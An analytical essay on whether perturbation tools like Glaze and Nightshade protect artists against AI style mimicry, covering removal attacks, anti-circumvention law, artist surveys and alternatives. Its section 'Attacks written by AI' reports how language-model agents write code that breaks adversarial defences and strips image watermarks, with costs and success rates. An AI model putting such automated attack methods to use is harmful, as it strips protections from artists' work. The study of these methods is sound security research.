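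This is good evidence about copying people and objects, but only indirect evidence about style. The test pictures were synthetic scenes, and the baselines did not include Glaze or Mist. A user who wants an artist's style doesn't need to preserve the subject. Style may also be easier to pick up when attention is spread out, because colour and brushwork appear throughout a picture, while a face occupies only one part. A direct test would use an editor to generate new subjects in the style of a protected artwork, and have people compare the results with those from the unprotected original.

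Researchers also disagree about whether to weaken or strengthen the editor's attention to the reference image. *DeContext as Defense* reports that weakening it consistently blocked edits by two earlier editors, but in Grebe and colleagues' test, half of the new-scene edits on FLUX.2 still succeeded. *Copying As Defense* (2026) argues that an editor that ignores the reference is often still free to follow the instruction. Its method instead makes the new picture depend so heavily on the reference early in the process that the editor reproduces the original. That would frustrate a forger, who already has a copy of the original. But the experiments did not include purification or other attempts to remove the perturbation.

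All of these methods need access to the editor's weights. VETO's perturbations still worked on fine-tuned and faster versions of the same editor, but an artist can't compute one directly against a commercial editor whose weights are secret. Zhao and colleagues found that a model may even erase a perturbation that wasn't computed for it. Companies that run such editors can refuse requests to copy an artist, as Grebe and colleagues note, but that protection depends on the company.

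### Does removing protection carry a legal risk?

US and EU law sometimes forbids people to get around technical measures that protect copyrighted works. If these rules covered perturbations, they could raise a forger's costs far more than computing does. How well the rules apply depends on what a perturbation prevents.

The US law is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which SDMI's lawyer cited against Felten's team. It bans bypassing a measure that controls access to a work. If a measure only restricts copying or another of the owner's rights, the law bans supplying tools to bypass it, but not bypassing it.

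A perturbation seems a poor fit for the first category. An access control must require viewers to apply some information or process, with the owner's authority, before they can access the work. A DVD player applies a key, but anyone can look at a protected picture on an artist's website without one.

The second category is more plausible but still an awkward fit. Fine-tuning involves copying pictures, which is one of the owner's exclusive rights, but a perturbation doesn't stop the copying. It spoils what a model learns from the copies, and copyright doesn't cover an artist's general style. An artist could argue that making copies useless for training restricts unauthorised copying in practice. Even if a court agreed, the ban would apply only to tools made or marketed mainly for circumvention, or with little other commercial use. It might cover a program built to strip Glaze, but almost certainly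 not an ordinary upscaler.

EU law looks more favourable to artists. The 2001 Copyright Directive covers technology designed to prevent or restrict acts that the rightholder has not authorised. Its examples include "encryption, scrambling or other transformation of the work", and a perturbation is arguably such a transformation. The directive also requires member states to prohibit circumvention itself when the person knows, or ought to know, that they are circumventing protection.

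In *Nintendo v PC Box* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that the law against circumventing technical protection covers only measures against acts that need the rightholder's permission. Copying pictures to train a model may need permission, but painting in someone's style doesn't. EU law also allows people to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, unless the rightholder has expressly reserved that use. A faint perturbation is not an express reservation, so artists would be wise to also add a clear, machine-readable one.

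A tool could qualify for legal protection even if cryptographers regard it as broken. In 2000 a US federal court rejected the argument that DVD scrambling was not "effective" because its 40-bit cipher was weak. But that case concerned an access control with a key, and *Nintendo v PC Box* concerned game consoles, so neither settles whether the law protects perturbations.

If a court did apply the US access-control rule, statutory damages could reach $2,500 per act of circumvention, so cleaning 20 pictures could cost as much as $50,000. With the earlier figures, about a one-in-300 chance of liability would make the imitation unprofitable. But artists can't tell from a finished imitation whether the forger cleaned the training pictures, and they would struggle to prove it against an anonymous hobbyist. The risk would fall mainly on companies whose records a court can inspect.

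### Attacks written by AI

The $4,000 estimate in the worked example was based on a human specialist doing the work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do the same job against image-classifier defences. The test set had 51 defence implementations from real research projects and 24 simplified ones written for teaching. A model received a defence's code and had to write a program that altered 1,000 pictures, within a fixed limit on how much each could change. The attack succeeded if the classifier's accuracy fell below half its normal level.

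The researchers split the work into the steps a human attacker would take. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best single model on the real projects in the March 2025 version, got this far:

| Step | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defended classifier correctly | 31 |
| Obtain a usable gradient | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Make a repeated attack work | 11 |

Many failures had little to do with security. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, because the models kept calling functions that version didn't have. The models also never managed the most adaptive part of the job, which is identifying a way around a defence's misleading gradient.

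The attempts cost from $0.51 per defence with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $3.74 with OpenAI's o1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13% of the real defences, or about $4 per success. If developing an attack in the worked example cost $4 instead of $4,000, a single forger could profit from it without sharing the cost.

Success rates rose within months. The version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) published that July reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and a combination of agents broke 37%. The combination broke 87% of the teaching versions, so messy code still accounted for much of the difficulty of breaking the real ones. These models are now more than a year old, so the scores are best read as a lower limit on what current models can do.

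Later systems have gone beyond applying standard attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents repeatedly wrote, tested and improved attacks on language models, and produced algorithms that beat more than 30 existing ones. *ProxyEraseAgent* (2026) uses an agent to attack watermarked images. The agent tries a sequence of edits and, because it can't use the real watermark detector, judges its progress with substitute detectors. It succeeded 94.8% of the time across 11 watermarking systems.

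Style mimicry is harder to automate in one respect. After each change to the cleaning method, an agent would have to fine-tune a model, then rely on an imperfect style score or ask a person. But at 18 minutes per run, it could try 80 variations in a day on one graphics card.

Kang and colleagues' study shows that AI can already handle the routine parts of an attack. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote the code and ran the experiments using Claude Opus 5.1 and 5.5, while the researchers supplied the ideas and reviewed the work. The experiments included protecting artworks, cleaning them with noisy upscaling, fine-tuning models and scoring the imitations. A forger using a known attack needs the same steps but no longer has to know how to program them.

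## What do artists need from a tool, and is a breakable one worth having?

Artists use protection tools for several reasons, and an attack that defeats a tool for one purpose may leave it useful for another. Glaze's makers started with artists' fear of a single forger. Ben Zhao, who runs the Chicago group with Heather Zheng, told University of Chicago Magazine that most of the artists he talks to dread finding a model with their name on it. An adaptive attack directly tests whether a tool can prevent this, because the attacker does what the forger would do.

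Other artists want to make scraping less rewarding. Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* describes a 2022 online meeting where Zhao suggested a tool to track how much of an artist's work had gone into a model, so the artist could claim a share of the profits. The illustrator Karla Ortiz preferred a tool that would produce bananas whenever someone put her name in a prompt. Zhao later told UChicago News that Nightshade was meant to give "a little bit of teeth to copyright".

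An attack only partly tests this second aim. It can show that a company could clean or filter protected pictures, but not whether the trouble of doing so would make the company more willing to pay artists. Shawn Shan, the lead developer of Glaze, called the tools a deterrent when MIT Technology Review asked him about LightShed in July 2025. He hoped that enough obstacles would make it easier for companies to work with artists than to work around them. That could happen even if every perturbation were removable, but there is no good evidence that it has. 80 Level, a trade site, reports that OpenAI describes the use of Glaze and Nightshade as abuse, and points out that only AI developers know how well the tools work. The word "abuse" shows that OpenAI dislikes the tools, but not that they have made its work harder or more expensive.

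A third aim is to gain time until the law protects artists from mimicry, so a tool only has to last until then. A published attack shows when skilled people could get past it, though ordinary forgers may take longer. This aim also depends on the law changing, because copyright does not currently protect a style.

Some artists simply want to refuse AI. Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States in spring 2024. Several avoided AI out of solidarity with other artists, whether or not this would change what companies did. One described fan-fiction writers who ask AI companies, at the top of a story, not to scrape it, and doubted that this would "actually stop anybody". For artists who want to refuse, it doesn't matter whether an attack can break a tool. But a written notice announces a refusal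 better than a perturbation that people can barely see. The tools may work better as a collective protest. According to the University of Cambridge, people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times by June 2025, a number that a politician can understand without knowing how either program works.

### What artists said in surveys

The largest survey about these tools is still the one that Glaze's makers ran before releasing the tool. Of the 1,207 respondents, 46% were full-time artists and 50% worked part-time or freelance. Shan and colleagues were surprised that many were less troubled by AI art itself than by companies taking existing work without permission or payment, neither of which a perturbation can provide.

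More than 95% of the artists posted work online. Of these, 53% expected to post less or remove work, if they hadn't already, and 55% of that group thought doing so would significantly affect their careers. This last group, a little over a quarter of all the artists, has the most to gain from a tool that works.

In a survey run by Glaze's makers, more than 88% of artists said they would like to use the tool after seeing examples of its output. Outsiders had not yet published a serious attack, so the figure is evidence of demand for a tool that works, but much weaker evidence of demand for one that users know to be breakable. Most artists also accepted visible changes to their work. About 92% were willing to post work protected with a perturbation budget of 0.05, and reducing the budget to 0.03 raised that share only to 94.3%, so roughly one artist in 17 seems to object to almost any alteration.

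More recently, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew surveyed 378 professional visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026 for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026). They asked artists recruited online for proof of their profession. Of all the artists surveyed, 99% disliked generative AI, 80% felt they were competing with it, and 54% said it had reduced their income. The researchers recruited partly through their own contacts and described the survey as being about AI's effects at work, so artists with a grievance were probably more likely to answer.

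Many of the troubles these artists described had little to do with style mimicry. Some had lost jobs, some had bosses who pressed them to use AI, and some had to work from AI images their clients sent. An employer who replaces an illustrator with generic AI pictures doesn't need to copy that illustrator's style, so much of this harm would continue even if Glaze were unbreakable.

### False security

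Hönig and colleagues object that artists may post pictures they would otherwise have withheld because they believe a tool protects them. If the protection fails, those artists are worse off than they would have been without it. The perturbation also makes the posted picture look worse, even if nobody ever tries to mimic the artist's style. The researchers think people who publicise a tool widely should be able to offer "exceptionally high degrees of confidence" that it works, especially as artists have no way to check how vulnerable their own style is.

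Artists also value the confidence the tools give them. Scientific American reports that the tools have given artists such as Zakuga some peace of mind. That is a real benefit for a worried artist, but someone who feels reassured might also post too much.

An example with invented figures shows who gains and who loses. Suppose an unprotected portfolio has a 30% chance of attracting a forger who does $20,000 of damage, for an expected loss of $6,000. One artist earns $10,000 by posting work online and posts it despite the risk. Another would earn only $5,000 and stays offline. Both then hear of a tool that lowers the risk to 27% but makes pictures look slightly worse, which costs each user $200 in sales. The second artist mistakenly believes the tool lowers the risk to 5%, and so starts posting.

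- The first artist's expected loss falls by $600, so after the $200 cost the tool is worth $400.
- The second artist earns $5,000, loses $200 in sales and has an expected loss of $5,400, which leaves them $600 worse off than if they had stayed offline.

With these figures, the tool does more harm than good if more than 40% of its users would otherwise have stayed offline. If it lowered the risk to 20%, both artists would gain, although the second would still greatly overestimate its protection. Accurate information would also prevent the harm, because an artist who knew the real risk was 27% would not post.

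The Glaze team's case is strongest for the first artist. In their conference slides, Shan, Cryan and colleagues used the example of Kelly McKernan, a painter who lives on commissions and online print sales, both of which depend on posting samples. More than 50 of McKernan's paintings were in LAION-5B, a huge public set of training images. An artist in that position can't wait for a perfect tool, and a commission saved this year isn't lost if someone breaks the tool next year. The team also says it has repeatedly told users about Glaze's limits on its website, on social media and by email, and that most artists understand they will have to keep updating their protection.

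In its reply to Hönig and colleagues, the Glaze team says the paper's key message is that nobody should release tools that might be broken, and that "imperfect protection is worse than no protection at all". Hönig and colleagues make a narrower claim, that insecure tools "may mislead artists to believe it is safe to release their work", and they compare those artists with ones who would have been more cautious without a tool. This concern applies to the second artist in the example but not the first. Hönig and colleagues also ask for other kinds of protection, mainly non-technical ones, rather than no protection.

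Still, the Glaze team had some reason to read the paper as it did. No perturbation tool can offer exceptionally high confidence, so taking that requirement seriously means advising against promoting any of them. The team may also have been replying to an earlier version with slightly different wording, since the published paper mentions Glaze 2.1, which the team announced in its reply.

### Is Glaze like antivirus software?

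The team compares Glaze to antivirus scanners, firewalls and spam filters, which are useful though imperfect. The comparison is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a defence needs a guarantee to be worth having, but it works less well after a defence fails. When an antivirus company learns about a new virus, it can update its customers' scanners to check old files as well as new ones, but an update to Glaze does nothing for copies that a forger has already saved.

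Antivirus companies also get more feedback. Customers send them suspicious files, and independent laboratories regularly test how many viruses each product catches. A forger works in private, and the artist may never find out that a tool has failed. Glaze doesn't send its makers this feedback either. According to the University of Chicago page, the program contacts them only to check for updates.

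But the difference is one of degree. If a thief gets through a firewall and copies a company's customer records, no update will undo the theft. Companies still buy firewalls because they have to be online anyway, like the first artist in the example. The comparison is much less reassuring for someone who would disconnect if they knew how weak the firewall was.

### Whose side is security research on?

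Another criticism targets the researchers who break such tools. In a 2021 study, Kendra Albert, Maggie Delano, Bogdan Kulynych and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar examined the social impact statements in adversarial machine-learning papers from NeurIPS 2020, a leading conference. They found most authors assumed that making a system robust is good whatever the system is for, and that attackers are bad and defenders are good. Albert and colleagues argued that these assumptions make it hard for researchers to see that an attack can protect people from a system that watches or controls them.

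This argument applies well to art protection. In the field's usual terms, the artist is attacking the forger's model, and a researcher who finds a better way to clean pictures is making that model more robust. Someone trained to see robustness as progress may not ask who benefits from it.

In 2020, Kulynych and three other researchers proposed the name "protective optimization technologies" for tools that let people push back against a system from outside, without its operator's cooperation. Such a tool might correct a harm, shift it or merely expose it. By that standard, Glaze could be worth having if it caused enough trouble for forgers and drew enough attention to artists' complaints, even if an expert could remove the perturbation. Taylor and colleagues argue that technologists have spent decades on software that stops ordinary people from copying large companies' work, but have done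 little to protect individual artists in the same way. They want researchers to build tools that give artists collective leverage over AI companies.

But a researcher's values have no effect on whether noisy upscaling works. Forgers can find the same weakness, and artists who don't know about it can't allow for it. Hönig and colleagues say their goal was to help artists decide how to protect their work. Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, one of the researchers behind LightShed, told the University of Cambridge that he saw the attack as "a chance to co-evolve defenses". More effort wouldn't necessarily have produced a tool that lasts, since the music industry's watermarks failed even though it had plenty of money.

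The criticism is harder to answer when it concerns what happens after an attack. Hönig and colleagues hope for better non-technical protection, but an attack paper doesn't provide any, and an artist whose tool has failed still has to decide what to post. A forger can use published code immediately, while many artists may never hear the warning. These are good reasons to tell toolmakers first and to explain the results to artists in plain language, but weaker reasons not to look for attacks, since artists would then know even less about the tools they rely on.

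### Do artists post more because they trust a tool?

Whether tools like Glaze do more harm than good depends heavily on how many users would otherwise have stayed offline, and nobody seems to have measured this. Jiang and colleagues say that how artists use Glaze and Nightshade remains understudied.

Brown Political Review reports that McKernan and another artist, Autumn Beverly, gave the two tools as a reason for putting their work back online after discovering that AI companies had scraped it. This is the change in behaviour that worries Hönig and colleagues. But AI companies already had some of these artists' work, so reposting it may have added less risk than posting new work. Both artists also appear in the Glaze team's slides, Beverly as a collaborator, and they probably knew more about the tool's limits than most users.

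According to the same article, online artists treat the tools as permanent protection, but Shan told MIT Technology Review that most artists understand the protection is temporary. A survey of users could settle this with one or two questions.

*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) is the closest to such a survey, with responses from 203 artists. Of these, 83% had taken some action in response to AI art, and 71% of those who had acted used Glaze. Posting less and posting at lower resolution were also common. Because the researchers asked about all of these, their data could show whether Glaze users had cut back less than other artists, but the paper reports only how common the responses were. Shan and Zhao are among the co-authors, and the researchers recruited through artists' own networks, so the share of Glaze users may be higher than among artists in general.

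The survey offers some evidence that artists can use a measure without trusting it. One topic was robots.txt, a file that lists the pages on a website that automated programs may not visit. Among artists who had never heard of it, 77% doubted that AI companies would obey it, but 47% of all the artists were interested in using it or already did. The survey's explanation may have encouraged them, since it described robots.txt as "an easy way for artists to protect their work", although it also included a warning that companies can ignore the file.

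Records of what artists post would be better evidence than their answers. Porres and Gomez-Villa (2024), in *At the edge of a generative cultural precipice*, counted uploads to ArtStation and DeviantArt from January 2021 to October 2023 by a sample of 250 artists with more than 2,000 followers. They also used a collection of about five million anime pictures. Artists who had posted before 2022 uploaded less over time, while newer artists uploaded more.

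Some of that pattern follows from how Porres and Gomez-Villa divided the artists. People who first posted after January 2022 had no earlier uploads to count, so their total could only rise at first. Any group of established users also shrinks as some lose interest. The data don't show who used a protection tool, and Glaze was available for only the last few months. The researchers warn against attributing artists' choices to the release of particular tools. A more useful study would follow artists before and after they start using a protection tool, compare them with similar artists who don't use one, and ask what they think it can do.

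### What else can artists do?

The surest protection is to stop posting. One of the 15 artists Taylor and colleagues interviewed now shares work only "person to person". But only one of the group made a living mainly from art. For people who do, an online presence is "basically people's livelihoods", an expert told Fast Company Middle East. Posting smaller pictures is less drastic, but doesn't protect much. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was designed for 512 by 512 pixel images, so a picture that looks good on a phone is usually big enough to train on.

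Artists can also use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers, the automated programs that collect pictures for AI companies, to stay away. When Liu and colleagues tested this on their own websites, most large AI companies' training crawlers obeyed the file, with ByteDance's as the main exception. Most of the crawlers that fetch pages for AI assistants did not. Banning all crawlers also hides artists from search engines, a risk Fast Company Middle East warns about, but the file can ban some crawlers and admit others.

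A bigger problem is that few artists use it. In the survey, 59% had never heard of robots.txt, and many portfolio sites don't let artists edit the file. Squarespace hosted about a fifth of the 1,182 artists' websites that Liu and colleagues examined. It has a switch for refusing AI crawlers, but only 17% of the artists there had turned it on. Services such as Cloudflare block crawlers themselves, so they don't rely on crawlers obeying robots.txt. However, their lists of crawlers had gaps, and they couldn't stop Google or Meta from training on a site's content.

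None of this stops a forger, who can save 20 pictures by hand. AI companies can make mimicry harder by refusing requests, though a forger who runs a downloaded model can avoid those refusals. After AI-generated pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli became popular in 2025, OpenAI said it would block some requests for the styles of living artists, according to the University of Cambridge.

Other artists focus on customers who don't want AI images. In the survey by Jiang and colleagues, one illustrator said that art directors immediately blacklist anyone they catch using AI, and another had clients who came partly because the illustrator didn't use it. Many conventions ban AI art from the areas where artists sell their work. Such rules help against every kind of AI competition, including the generic pictures that Glaze doesn't prevent, but they vary by trade, and artists employed by large companies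 more often reported pressure to use AI.

| Measure | Against a forger | Against a company's crawlers | Main cost or obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop posting | Protects new work | Protects new work | Lost customers |
| Post small pictures | Little help | Little help | Work looks less impressive |
| robots.txt | No help | Works if the company complies | Many hosts don't allow it |
| Block crawlers | No help | Stronger, with gaps | Needs control over the site |
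| Glaze or a similar tool | Helps if the forger does nothing about it | Uncertain | Visible changes and processing time |
| Work for clients who refuse AI | Shrinks the forger's market | No help | Fewer possible clients |

Artists can combine most of these. Ortiz is suing the makers of AI image generators alongside two other artists, and in ABC News' *Artists are taking things into their own hands to protect their work* she also calls technology like Glaze key to protecting artists. For someone who has to post anyway, adding a perturbation is a small burden, and even weak protection may be worth it. Someone who is unsure whether to post can avoid false security by deciding as if the tool did nothing, and using it only if they still choose to post. But if a tool does work well, this rule will keep some artists offline who could have posted safely.
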